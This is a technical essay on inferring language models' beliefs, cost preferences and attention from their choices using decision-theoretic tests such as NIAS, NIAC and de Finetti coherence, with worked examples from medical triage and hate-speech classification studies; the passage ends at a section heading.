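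These checks don't protect against systematic error. Noise and averaging don't change the typical report, so a model that always reports half the odds it acts on would pass both checks even though its estimated cost ratio would be wrong by a factor of two. It would be safer to infer the belief from choices too. An experimenter can offer the model a choice between a bet that pays if the patient is ill and a bet for the same prize with a stated chance of winning, then vary the stated chance until the model switches. Because the prize is the same in both bets, the switching point depends only on the belief. This method still assumes that the model values an imaginary prize.

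Another option is to accept that the data cannot fully separate preferences from the other influences on a choice, and to report the uncertainty. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for repeated games. It estimates a model's preferences together with the limits on how it acts on them, such as how heavily it discounts later rounds, and averages over all the combinations that fit. Since a strange choice can come from an unusual preference or from poor planning, the estimated range for the preferences is wider than if the analysis assumed one way of planning. The same approach to the medical tasks would let a model's belief differ from what it reports by some unknown factor, and would probably make the estimated cost ratios much less precise.

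### Stated costs in eight wordings

A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), removes one of the unknowns by telling the model the costs. It tested six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. The researchers first asked for a probability five times, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a fresh context, they gave the model the same evidence and one of five pairs of costs, and asked for a probability and an action together.

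In one case a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Acting is the better choice when the probability of dropping out is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}} = \frac{100}{1{,}100} \approx 9\%$$

Each problem appeared in eight wordings. Some described a protective step or an insurance policy, and others described a bet, a trade, a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one, or just a ratio of costs. All eight had the same threshold, and the researchers checked that a reader could recover it from every prompt. The wordings are equivalent frames in the sense used here, at least with respect to the decision rule.

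The design separates two mistakes that can lead to the same decision. Suppose a model first gives the student a 20% chance of dropping out and then decides against support. If it now reports 5%, its action follows from its new belief, and the mistake was to let the payoffs change that belief. If it still reports 20%, its belief did not change and it misapplied the payoffs. Before training, the small models made both mistakes. They changed their probabilities once payoffs appeared, and they acted against the probabilities they had just reported.

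Part of any change in the probability is sampling noise, which the study estimates and corrects for. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a new answer will differ from the mean of five earlier ones by about 9 points on average even when nothing has shifted, so an average change of 9 points before correction would not be evidence of a shift.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their original probability and choose the action it implied under the stated costs. This made the models substantially more coherent, and much of the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings left out of the training. Consistency between frames is therefore at least partly a skill that small models lack and can learn. However, the models were given the costs, so the result shows that they can apply a given utility across different wordings, not that they have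 one of their own.

The study also trained models to decline when the prompt leaves out one of the costs. This is sensible for a decision aid, since the threshold depends on both costs. But the May paper's method would not work on these models. It relies on models supplying the missing costs themselves, and a model that always asks for the costs reveals no default preference between errors.

### Whether there is a belief to ask for

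Some people object to the whole procedure, arguing that language models have no beliefs. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) turns this objection into a comic dialogue. A speaker tries to present a study of medical decisions by language models, but audience members reject the word "beliefs". The speaker offers "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors" in turn, and the audience raises a new complaint about each until time runs out.

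The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how someone asks for them, often violate the rules of probability, and do not always explain what people do. The speaker adds that if beliefs should correspond to behavior, researchers can test whether they do. In the comments, Hullman says the post does not argue for casually using the word "belief" for whatever a model professes to believe. The speaker's difficulty is that decision theory has no other conventional name for the probability an agent reports. One reader replies that the word still invites people to treat a machine as a person, which is a fair concern about how such studies reach the public.

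Much of the dispute doesn't affect the inference, because the definition of belief used here requires no inner experience. The objection does matter if it is a claim about behavior, namely that the probabilities a model reports have no connection with what it does. The February tests show that this claim is false for these four models. Their decisions mostly follow their reported probabilities, and in the best cases the reports leave out little of the information used in the decisions.

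Economists often pay people according to the accuracy of their reported probabilities, using a formula that rewards honesty. The speaker in the dialogue doubts that announcing such a formula in a prompt would do anything, because a model does not experience the reward. The February paper told models that it would score them by the absolute difference between their probability and the outcome. This rule rewards exaggeration, since an agent that believes an event is 30% likely does best by reporting 0%. GPT-5 High's answers moved by 0.06 on average, less than they varied between repetitions. It evidently did not optimize for the score, though the prompt also asked for its best estimate. Llama's answers moved by 0.22, about the same as when the prompt announced a rule that rewards honesty, so it seems to have reacted to the added text and not to the incentive.

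Wilder argues that talk of beliefs is useful when an agent's behavior is coherent enough to predict one answer from the last. He accepts that this requires a standard of rational behavior, since sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain anything. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result for goals. No agent fully meets the standard, so we need to ask how far a given model falls short on a given kind of task.

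He leaves open whether the belief belongs to the underlying model, the model together with its instructions, or the character that a whole conversation has produced. The two-step method depends on the answer, because it takes a probability from one context and a decision from another and treats them as coming from a single agent. A prompt that asks for two numbers may make the model answer somewhat like a statistician, while one that asks for a diagnosis may make it answer somewhat like a cautious doctor. The estimated costs would then combine the statistician's beliefs with the doctor's decisions. Giving both prompts the same explicit role is an easy precaution, and repeating the exercise with a second role would show whether the estimated costs belong to the model or to the role.

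## Recovering what information a model used

Yamin and colleagues relied on probabilities that the models reported. An experimenter who knows the right answer in every case can instead infer beliefs from choices. If a model treats 300 patients and 90 turn out to be ill, it must have put the chance of illness at 30% on average when it decided to treat, provided it interpreted its evidence correctly. Economists use this idea to work out whether a frame changed what people wanted or only what they noticed.

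### The belief behind an action

The full method requires the true state in each case, the prior, the utility of each outcome, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose 100 of 800 patients are ill, so the prior probability of illness is 1 in 8, and a model decides whom to treat under two wordings of the prompt.

| | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Share ill among the treated | Share ill among the untreated |
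|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90 of 100 | 210 of 700 | 30% | 2% |
| Second wording | 60 of 100 | 140 of 700 | 30% | 6.7% |

Let $P(a,\omega)$ be the share of all cases in which the state is $\omega$ and the agent takes action $a$. The revealed posterior of action $a$ is the distribution of states among the cases where the agent took it:

$$\gamma^a(\omega) = \frac{P(a,\omega)}{\sum_{\nu} P(a,\nu)}$$

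Under both wordings, the model's choice to treat a patient implies that it believed the patient had a 30% chance of being ill. Under the second wording, it behaves as if it overlooked a third of the positive tests and acted on the rest as before. Its decisions differ for 100 patients, but its preferences need not have changed.

A revealed posterior is an average, so the model may have put the risk of illness at 26% for some treated patients and 60% for others. Caplin and Martin therefore treat revealed posteriors as a lower limit on how well informed an agent was. This limit can be far too low. A model that gives a missed illness only twice the weight of a false alarm would treat none of these patients, because a 30% risk would be too low to justify treatment. Its choices would then reveal only the prior, even if it had read every test result perfectly.

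### No improving action switches

The first condition for choices to make sense is that the agent could not have done better by replacing one action with another everywhere it took it. Caplin and Martin call this "no improving action switches", or NIAS. With $u(a,\omega)$ for the utility of taking action $a$ in state $\omega$, it requires that for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$

$$\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega)$$

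Let $c$ be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed illness. Under the first wording, leaving all 300 treated patients untreated would avoid 210 false alarms but add 90 missed illnesses, so treating them makes sense only if $90c \ge 210$, or $c$ is at least 2.33. Treating the other 500 would prevent 10 missed illnesses but cause 490 false alarms, so leaving them untreated makes sense only if $10c \le 490$, or $c$ is at most 49. The same calculation for the second wording puts $c$ between 2.33 and 14. A model with $c = 3$ could have made both sets of choices.

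Caplin and Martin prove that NIAS is sufficient as well as necessary. If a utility function satisfies NIAS in every frame, then for each frame there is some information structure with which an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility would make exactly the observed choices. The proof gives the agent one signal for each action and sets its belief after that signal to the action's revealed posterior.

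However, the condition is very weak for two actions and two states when the experimenter does not know the cost ratio. There are seven healthy patients for every ill one, so a model with a cost ratio of 7 is undecided about treating a patient before it sees any evidence. Even slight evidence that the patient is ill would then justify treatment. A ratio of 7 therefore satisfies the condition under every wording in which treated patients are ill more often than untreated ones.

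Almost any framing effect could therefore count as a change in information. Suppose a third wording led the model to treat 95 of the ill patients and 560 of the healthy ones. Any ratio between 5.9 and 14 would fit the choices under all three wordings, even though the model seems to give much more weight to avoiding missed illnesses under the third. If the experimenter knows that the ratio is 3, the choices under the third wording don't fit, because only 14.5% of the patients treated are ill, and treatment is worthwhile only above 25%.

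Specifying the costs in the prompt makes the test stronger, but it then no longer measures the model's own preference. An experimenter can instead add groups of patients with other base rates. A ratio of 7 has no special advantage in a group where half of the patients are ill, so a single ratio that fits every group and every wording would be better evidence of a stable preference.

### When one frame informs better than another

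Caplin and Martin use these conditions to compare frames without knowing the agent's utility function. They define the value of information in frame $f$ as the average utility the agent obtains there:

$$\sum_a \sum_\omega P_f(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega)$$

One frame ranks above another if its value is at least as high for every utility function that passes NIAS in both frames. In the patient example, the first wording leads to 10 missed illnesses and 210 false alarms, and the second leads to 40 and 140. The first is at least as good whenever $10c + 210 \le 40c + 140$, which again means $c$ is at least 2.33. This holds for every ratio $c$ that passes NIAS, so the first wording ranks above the second.

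A quicker check uses a result by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone could reproduce the choices in one frame by randomly altering the choices in another, without looking at the cases again, the reproduced choices cannot contain more information than the originals. Randomly changing a third of the first wording's "treat" decisions to "do not treat" reproduces the second wording's rates. Caplin and Martin show that this check is decisive for two actions and two states, as long as there are more than two distinct outcomes. In larger problems, one frame can rank above another even when neither frame's choices can be reproduced from the other's in this way.

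The main example is a choice between two health plans. One is cheaper, and the other gives better access to doctors in about half of the cases and the same access in the rest. A plain-language description raises the share of people who choose the cheaper plan from 80% to 90% when access is the same, and from 20% to 70% when the other plan's access is better. The first change looks like an improvement on its own, but the second shows that the description made people pay less attention to access, and the ordinary description ranks above it. In the same way, a prompt that makes a model treat more ill patients may only be making it treat more patients, whether or not they are ill.

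Caplin and Martin estimate that about half of all possible pairs of data sets in this setting pass NIAS, and that one frame ranks above the other in about two-thirds of those. The first figure is due to the weakness described above. If the utilities are unknown, two frames pass together whenever choices lean the same way in both, which happens half the time by chance.

### Attention that responds to the stakes

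NIAS takes the agent's information as given. In 2003, Christopher Sims introduced the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that the agent also chooses how much to learn, weighing better decisions against the attention they require. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed in 2015 how to test this using several decision problems with different stakes.

Let $V_i(P_j)$ be the most that an agent could earn in problem $i$ with the information its choices revealed in problem $j$:

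$$V_i(P_j) = \sum_a \max_b \sum_\omega P_j(a,\omega)\,u_i(b,\omega)$$

The condition "no improving attention cycles", or NIAC, requires that for any sequence of problems $1, \dots, J$, with problem 1 following problem $J$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} V_j(P_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} V_j(P_{j+1})$$

Under NIAC, the agent could not have increased its total utility by reassigning the information it used among the problems. This reassignment leaves the total cost of information unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't need to know that cost to test the condition. For known utilities, choices satisfy both NIAS and NIAC if and only if rational inattention with some cost of information can explain them.

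Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, apply the conditions to an experiment in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. A correct answer earned points toward a cash prize. People were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 71% when it earned 40. They could therefore expect to earn $0.67 \times 5 + 0.71 \times 40 = 31.75$ points over the two problems. Using the information from each problem in the other would have given $0.71 \times 5 + 0.67 \times 40 = 30.35$ points, which is less, so the choices pass NIAC. In a comparison like this one, NIAC requires only that accuracy does not fall as the reward rises.

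Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that NIAC is equivalent to a version of Afriat's inequalities, which are used to test budget choices. In this version, $\lambda$, the value of an extra unit of money, must be the same in every problem.

### Hate speech in distorted text

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) applied this approach to GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0. The models labeled 200 hateful and 200 harmless social media comments as "hate speech" or "not hate speech" at each of 11 levels of distortion. The level is the chance that the experimenters altered a given word by scrambling, replacing, deleting or inserting letters. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 at four of the levels. The last two columns assume that a comment is equally likely to be hateful or harmless.

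| Chance of altering each word | "Not hate" given to harmless texts | "Not hate" given to hateful texts | Belief in harmlessness revealed by "not hate" | Belief in hate revealed by "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 11% | 89% | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | 21% | 81% | 87% |
| 80% | 93.5% | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| 100% | 98% | 79% | 55% | 91% |

For clean text, the answer "not hate" reveals a belief of $0.88/(0.88 + 0.11)$, or 89%, that the text is harmless. At full distortion, the same answer reveals a belief of $0.98/(0.98 + 0.79)$, or 55%. As distortion increased, the model answered "hate" less often but about as reliably. It seems to have answered "hate" when it found recognizable evidence of hate and "not hate" otherwise.

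If both kinds of text are equally likely and every correct answer earns the same reward, NIAS for "not hate" becomes

$$0.5 \times P(\text{not hate} \mid \text{harmless}) \;\ge\; 0.5 \times P(\text{not hate} \mid \text{hateful})$$

The requirement for "hate" reduces to the same inequality. The model passes if it answers "not hate" at least as often for harmless texts as for hateful ones. Any classifier that beats chance meets this standard, so passing is weak evidence of good decision-making. GPT-5.2 passed at full distortion with an accuracy of 59.5%.

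The result also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of hate is $h$, answering "not hate" at full distortion is justified only when

$$(1-h) \times 0.98 \;\ge\; h \times 0.79$$

which means that $h$ can be at most 55%. With a prior of 60%, 55% of the texts that the model labels "not hate" would be hateful, and it would do better to label all of them "hate". The fully distorted data would then fail NIAS. The limit for clean text is much higher, at 89%.

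The share of hateful comments also has a lower limit of 12%, below which most of the clean comments that the model labels "hate" are harmless. Its answers would therefore fail on many real platforms unless missing hate is worse than flagging a harmless comment. The experimenters chose the even split, and Caplin and Martin justify assuming that an agent knows such frequencies by supposing that it has learned them through trial and error. A model that gets no feedback on its answers can't learn them this way, so its actual prior has to be checked separately.

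Zhao and Abdi use a stricter version of NIAS. They assume that distortion makes some hateful texts look harmless, and they judge the model by whether its answers fit how the texts look. They cannot observe how often this happens, so they require the model to pass for every possible rate. The model therefore passes exactly when it flags harmless texts at most a third as often as hateful ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 12% of harmless texts and 89% of hateful texts without distortion, and 2% and 21% at full distortion. It passed at all 11 distortion levels, and Zhao and Abdi found no significant violation by the other three models.

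They conclude that the models' behavior is consistent with rational inattention, but an agent that cannot choose its attention can also pass NIAS. The theory's distinctive prediction is that attention responds to the stakes. Their experiment never changed the reward, and they acknowledge that NIAC therefore places no restriction on the data.

### Ranking the distorted texts

Distorting a comment can destroy information, so distorted and clean comments are not equivalent frames in the sense used so far. They still fit Caplin and Martin's framework, which requires only that the frame not change the outcomes or preferences. We can therefore ask whether GPT-5.2's choices alone show that clean text informed it better than distorted text did.

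The answer seems obvious, but with only the clean and the fully distorted texts, the data narrowly fail to show it. If a false flag costs $F$ times as much as a missed hateful text, the choices in these two conditions pass NIAS for any $F$ between 0.81 and 7.4. Clean text gives better results only when

$$0.12F + 0.11 < 0.02F + 0.79$$

or when $F$ is below 6.8. At $F = 7$, someone who cared mainly about not flagging harmless comments would get slightly better results from the fully distorted texts, because the model flagged so few of them.

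Adding the other nine levels resolves this, because the same utility function must then pass at all 11, which narrows $F$ to between 0.81 and 4.8. Clean text gives better results throughout that range, so it ranks above full distortion. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a new frame can only remove conclusions about what an agent prefers, but here the extra frames made a conclusion possible by ruling out some utility functions.

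These limits depend on small counts. At full distortion, the model flagged 4 of the 200 harmless texts (2%). If it had flagged 6, clean text would have ranked higher even without the other levels.

The way Zhao and Abdi grouped the texts is a more serious problem. They sent several texts to a model at once and found that one hateful text could make it more likely to label the others "hate". To reduce this effect, they put only texts with the same correct label in each batch. A model could then use an easy text to classify a heavily distorted one in the same batch. Some of the information its answers reveal may therefore have come from the other texts, and the 200 answers for each type of text are not independent. Sending each text in a fresh context would fix both problems.

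### A price for information

Zhao and Abdi also estimate how costly information is for each model. In their version of rational inattention, the agent maximizes

$$E[U] - \lambda I$$

where $E[U]$ is expected reward and $I$ is the mutual information between the state and the answer, a measure of how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the state. The parameter $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of information. An agent with a higher $\lambda$ learns less and makes more mistakes.

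The data identify only the ratio of the reward to $\lambda$, so Zhao and Abdi set the reward to 1 for every model. For clean text and even priors, their formula then implies an accuracy of

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1 + e^{1/\lambda}}$$

The table shows this accuracy next to their estimates from two samples, both distorted with the same mix of alterations.

| Model | $\lambda$, 400 texts | Implied accuracy | $\lambda$, 1,000 texts | Implied accuracy |
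|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 86% | 0.461 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 83% | 0.345 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.680 | 81% | 0.556 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.850 | 76% | 0.596 | 84% |

Zhao and Abdi present $\lambda$ as a measure of a model's attention strategy that goes beyond accuracy. But when the reward never changes, $\lambda$ is accuracy adjusted for distortion and expressed on another scale. A model may also make mistakes because it lacks knowledge or distinguishes rude from hateful comments differently from the people who labeled them. Such a model could read every word carefully and still get a high estimated price of information.

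The estimates vary too much to describe a fixed trait. For GPT-5.2, $\lambda$ fell by almost half between the samples, and the model moved from second place to first. Zhao and Abdi emphasize that $\lambda$ changed little when they used other kinds of distortion, and for GPT-5.2 it stayed between 0.345 and 0.399 in the larger sample, so the choice of texts mattered more than the kind of distortion. The fit is also imperfect. GPT-5.2 labeled 88.5% of the clean texts correctly in the smaller sample, but its estimated $\lambda$ implies 83%.

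A better estimate would require varying the reward for correct answers. If accuracy rose with the reward as the formula predicts, $\lambda$ would provide information that accuracy at a single reward does not.

### Utilities reconstructed from answers

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses NIAS and a pairwise version of NIAC to reconstruct a model's utility function. The method searches for utilities and information costs that satisfy both conditions in at least two environments. Many solutions usually exist, so the paper gives two ways to pick one. The first chooses the utilities that satisfy the conditions by the widest margin. The second chooses the utilities with the smallest total size, which sets as many of them as possible to zero.

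In Jain and Krishnamurthy's example, an agent built on a language model sorts comments into six levels of hate speech. From 200 pairs, each containing a comment's true level and the agent's answer, the widest-margin method assigns high utilities to correct answers, with the highest for recognizing the most toxic level. They interpret this as the agent placing the most value on classifying the most toxic comments correctly.

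The data may not support that interpretation. If most of the comments given each label belong at that level, a utility function that rewards all correct answers equally also passes NIAS. The extra weight on toxic comments could then come from the rule for choosing among solutions. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the widest-margin solution need not be close to the true utility. The sample is also small, with fewer than six observations on average for each of the 36 combinations of level and answer.

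NIAC does little to narrow the choice here, because the method allows a different utility function in each environment. If equal rewards for correct answers pass NIAS in every environment, an analyst can satisfy NIAC by assigning larger rewards to the environments where the agent happened to be more accurate. In the experiment with the colored balls, the experimenters set the rewards in advance, so people's choices could have failed NIAC. Researchers would also need to set the rewards in advance to learn whether a language model's attention responds to them.

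### Fixed capacity or chosen attention

Rational inattention with a price on information assumes that an agent can learn more by paying more. The alternative is that it has a fixed set of ways to learn, and can choose among them but never add to them. Caplin and colleagues prove that choices fit this fixed-capacity theory if and only if, for every pair of problems $i$ and $j$, including a problem paired with itself,

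$$\sum_a \sum_\omega P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(a,\omega) \;\ge\; V_i(P_j)$$

They call this condition "no improving switches", or NIS. The left side is what the agent earned in problem $i$, so pairing a problem with itself gives NIAS. Requiring the condition for every pair of problems is stricter than requiring both NIAS and NIAC. In the ball experiment, people earned $0.67 \times 5 = 3.35$ points on average when a correct answer was worth 5. With the information they used for the larger reward, they would have earned $0.71 \times 5 = 3.55$, so their choices violate NIS. People could have been more accurate for 5 points but did not make the effort. With two equally likely states and one reward for any correct answer, NIS requires the same accuracy at every reward.

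Human choices failed NIS in most of the tasks that Caplin and colleagues examined, including counting dots and identifying the most common shape. They found no clear evidence of failure when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because extra effort does not help much with that task.

It seems natural to describe a language model that answers in one token as having a fixed capacity, because its weights don't change after training and it does the same amount of computation for any prompt of a given length, whatever the stakes. A different wording may change which parts of the prompt the model uses without changing its capacity.

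The best evidence on trained networks comes from an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, who took a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and varied its loss function, the formula that penalizes errors during training. The network's predictions passed NIAS and NIAC but failed NIS. The result suggests that training can change how much a network learns from an image, as the theory of chosen attention would predict. Because each loss function produced a differently trained network, the result does not show that a finished network extracts more information from an image when a prompt mentions higher stakes.

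Some language models can choose how much information to gather. A reasoning model can write a longer analysis before it answers, and the models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment decided which cards to open. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examined nine models that search for documents and traced where confirmation bias entered. In two GPT-5.6 models it entered through the documents the search returned, and in Qwen3-Next through the model's choice of which documents to open. In three other models it appeared only after they had opened the documents, and the remaining three showed no detectable effect. A theory of chosen attention could apply to the GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3-Next, but the bias that appeared after opening seems to concern how a model used information it already had.

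A simple experiment could distinguish the two theories by giving a model the same texts several times in fresh contexts, with a different stated reward for a correct answer each time. Equal accuracy at every reward would fit fixed capacity. Accuracy that rose with the reward would fit chosen attention, and accuracy that fell would fit neither. The experiment would also need a control prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the reward, because added text can change a model's answers regardless of the text's meaning.

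### Why attention layers do not settle the question

Jain and Krishnamurthy argue more directly for chosen attention. Attention layers in language models assign a weight to each earlier token and combine information from those tokens accordingly. Jain and Krishnamurthy describe this mechanism as a special type of rational inattention, since both prioritize some information over the rest.

Attention in a language model only superficially resembles attention in economics. An economic agent that attends less learns less but saves effort. The weights in a standard attention layer always add up to 1, so the layer cannot save effort by attending less overall. It computes the weights with a formula fixed in training and does not weigh the value of information against the effort of acquiring it. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), a philosophical paper, also doubts that the technical term "attention"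 refers to attention in the ordinary sense.

The presence of attention layers also does not predict whether a model's choices will pass the tests. If correct answers earned the reward, a model with attention layers that was trained to label harmless texts "hate" and hateful texts "not hate" would fail NIAS. Zhao and Abdi cite earlier work that applies the same framework to convolutional networks, an older image-processing design that does not need attention layers.

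Attention weights are also poor evidence of what a model used. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied cases in which models ranked two risks and then acted against that ranking. If the models had stopped attending to the relevant facts, the weights on those facts should have been lower in these cases, but the study found no stable drop.

The study then removed the direction of the risk from the model's earlier answers and compared its choices with those it made after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The effect varied between models, and the study detected none for Qwen3.5-27B. Such an edit directly tests whether a piece of information affects a choice, but a null result can have more than one explanation. Qwen may have ignored the risk, or it may have worked out the ranking again from the facts still in the prompt.

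## Checking the assumptions about priors and updating

To infer what information a model picked up, an analyst has to know the model's prior and assume that the model updates it by Bayes' rule. A wrong prior can change the test result. For example, the fully distorted hate-speech data fail the test once the prior probability of hate exceeds 55%. A wrong prior can also distort the estimated preferences. Suppose a model gives a missed illness three times the weight of a false alarm, and its prior probability of illness is 1 in 4 when only 1 patient in 8 is ill. Its prior odds are 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 7, so an analyst who uses the true share will estimate that it gives a missed illness seven times the weight of a false alarm instead of three.

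The analysis makes four assumptions, each of which needs its own test.

| Assumption | A model that breaks it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has one prior for the task, from training or from the prompt. | It puts illness at 60% and the absence of illness at 60%. | Ask about logically related events and check whether one probability distribution fits all the answers. |
| The prior matches the analyst's. | It assumes that 1 patient in 4 is ill when 1 in 8 is. | Ask for the prior or infer it, then compare it with the base rate. |
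| The prior is the same in every frame. | It assumes 1 in 8 under one wording and 1 in 13 under another. | Ask under each wording before giving any evidence. |
| The model updates by Bayes' rule. | It starts at 1 in 8 and stays there after a positive test. | Compare its posterior with the one that its own prior and its own view of the test imply. |

### Probabilities that fit together

The first test is based on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. It treats each probability a model reports as the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A model that assigns 60% to illness and 60% to no illness would buy both tickets for 0.60 each. It would pay 1.20 and get back 1, losing 0.20 whether or not the patient is ill. De Finetti proved that an opponent can find bets that guarantee such a loss if and only if no probability distribution fits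 all the reported numbers.

Andrews turns the theorem into a score. Let $p(E_i)$ be the reported probability of event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the number of tickets on it that the opponent buys, with negative numbers for sales. The score is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee with at most one ticket in total:

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(1_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\bigr), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

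Here $1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if event $E_i$ happens in state $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the opponent sells half a ticket of each kind and earns 0.10 in either state. The score is 0 only when the probabilities are coherent.

Some incoherence is noise. If a model's answers scatter around coherent values with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation will differ from 100% by about 11 points on average. An experimenter should therefore average repeated answers before calculating the score. The test should also include sets of more than two events, because a model that says 50% to everything passes on an event and its negation but fails on three mutually exclusive diagnoses.

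Asking for the chance of success in one context and the chance of failure in another tests both coherence and framing. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, the analyst has no single belief to use in the cost calculation. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a patient is ill in one context and a 60% chance that the patient is healthy in another, and is indifferent between treating and not treating. The first answer implies that the cost of missing the illness is 0.67 times the cost of unnecessary treatment, while the second, which puts the chance of illness at 40%, implies a ratio of 1.5.

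In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts of real events were consistent. As Andrews describes it, they asked models about negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities, and measured the improvement an adversary could guarantee without knowing the outcomes. For example, if a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not the event happens. They found substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Andrews adds that Chandak and colleagues (2025) reduced the violations by training a model on the outcomes of forecasts, without targeting consistency.

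No test so far suggests that models are exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations of beliefs and argues for measuring how far they depart from it. A small departure affects inferred preferences mainly when the model is close to changing its decision.

### Finding a model's prior

Stating the base rate in the prompt may not be enough to make the model's prior match the analyst's. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of flips from biased coins and found that the observed flips outweighed explicit statements about the bias. They also found that the models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the remaining error came from poor priors. An analyst who assumes the wrong prior could mistake error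 from a poor prior for bad updating.

Researchers can also infer a prior from a chain of answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted this method from experiments with people. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each at temperature 1, and took the final predictions as samples from GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

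The patient example shows why this can work. An experimenter starts with an ill patient, draws a test result, shows the model only that result and asks whether the patient is ill. The model's answer becomes the true state of the next patient, and repeating these steps produces a chain of answers. Suppose the model's prior is 1 in 8, and it answers "ill" with a probability equal to its posterior, which is 30% after a positive test and 2% after a negative one. The share of chains in which it answers "ill" is 27% at the first step, 15% at the second and 13% at the third, and it settles at 12.5%, which is the model's prior, even though nobody asked the model to state it.

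This requires the model to update by Bayes' rule, to assume the same test accuracy as the experimenter, and to sample its answers from the posterior. A model that always gives the more likely answer will say "healthy" after every result, because both probabilities of illness, 30% and 2%, are below half. The chain then settles at 0%, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model's prior probability of illness is zero.

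Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, raised this problem about one of Zhu and Griffiths's results. GPT-4 saw how many of 10 coin flips were heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Its chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if it expected coins to be completely biased. But a model with no such expectation would produce the same pattern if it repeated the observed proportion, because chance eventually produces 10 heads or 10 tails, after which the proportion never changes.

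They address this by varying the starting point. If a model samples from a posterior, its chains should end up with the same distribution wherever they start. Copying instead preserves the average across chains, so 30% of chains that start with 3 heads out of 10 end at all heads. GPT-4o-mini's results matched the copying pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and none of these distributions was concentrated at both extremes. In the lifespan task, all six models tested reached similar distributions from different starts.

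The check can rule out a prior but can't confirm one. GPT-4o ended at 100% heads from every start, as it might if it held a stable belief, but Cui and Yu traced this to a tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which means a chain can stop only at all heads. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result is doubtful but not refuted. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites evidence that non-Bayesian learners can produce similar dynamics, which is another reason not to treat convergence as proof of Bayesian updating.

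A better check is whether the inferred prior predicts new answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on GPT-4's judgments about whether a protein switches a gene on or off, and the inferred prior added little over a uniform prior, which treats every causal strength as equally likely. When the protein promoted the gene, predictions from the inferred prior correlated with GPT-4's new judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the inferred prior's typical error was slightly larger.

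### Keeping the prior fixed across frames

An experimenter can test the third assumption by asking for the prior under each wording, in fresh contexts, and checking whether the answers vary more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) has a suitable set of questions. For each pair of claims about medicine, elections or geopolitics, it asks which is more likely, using nine versions of the question, three equivalent phrasings of the claims and both orders, which makes 54 prompts per pair. The study pools the answers into one scale for each model and subject. Fitting a separate scale to each version would show whether the prior depends on the wording.

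*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., February 2026) provides some evidence about the probabilities models give for patients already described in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities shifted when the prompt merely announced a scoring rule, which shows that its beliefs were unstable even when the case description stayed the same. When the prompt announced a squared-error rule to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, their probabilities changed about as much as they did when the standard question was repeated, or less. That result is encouraging but narrow, because gain or loss wording changes the case description.

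### Updating on evidence

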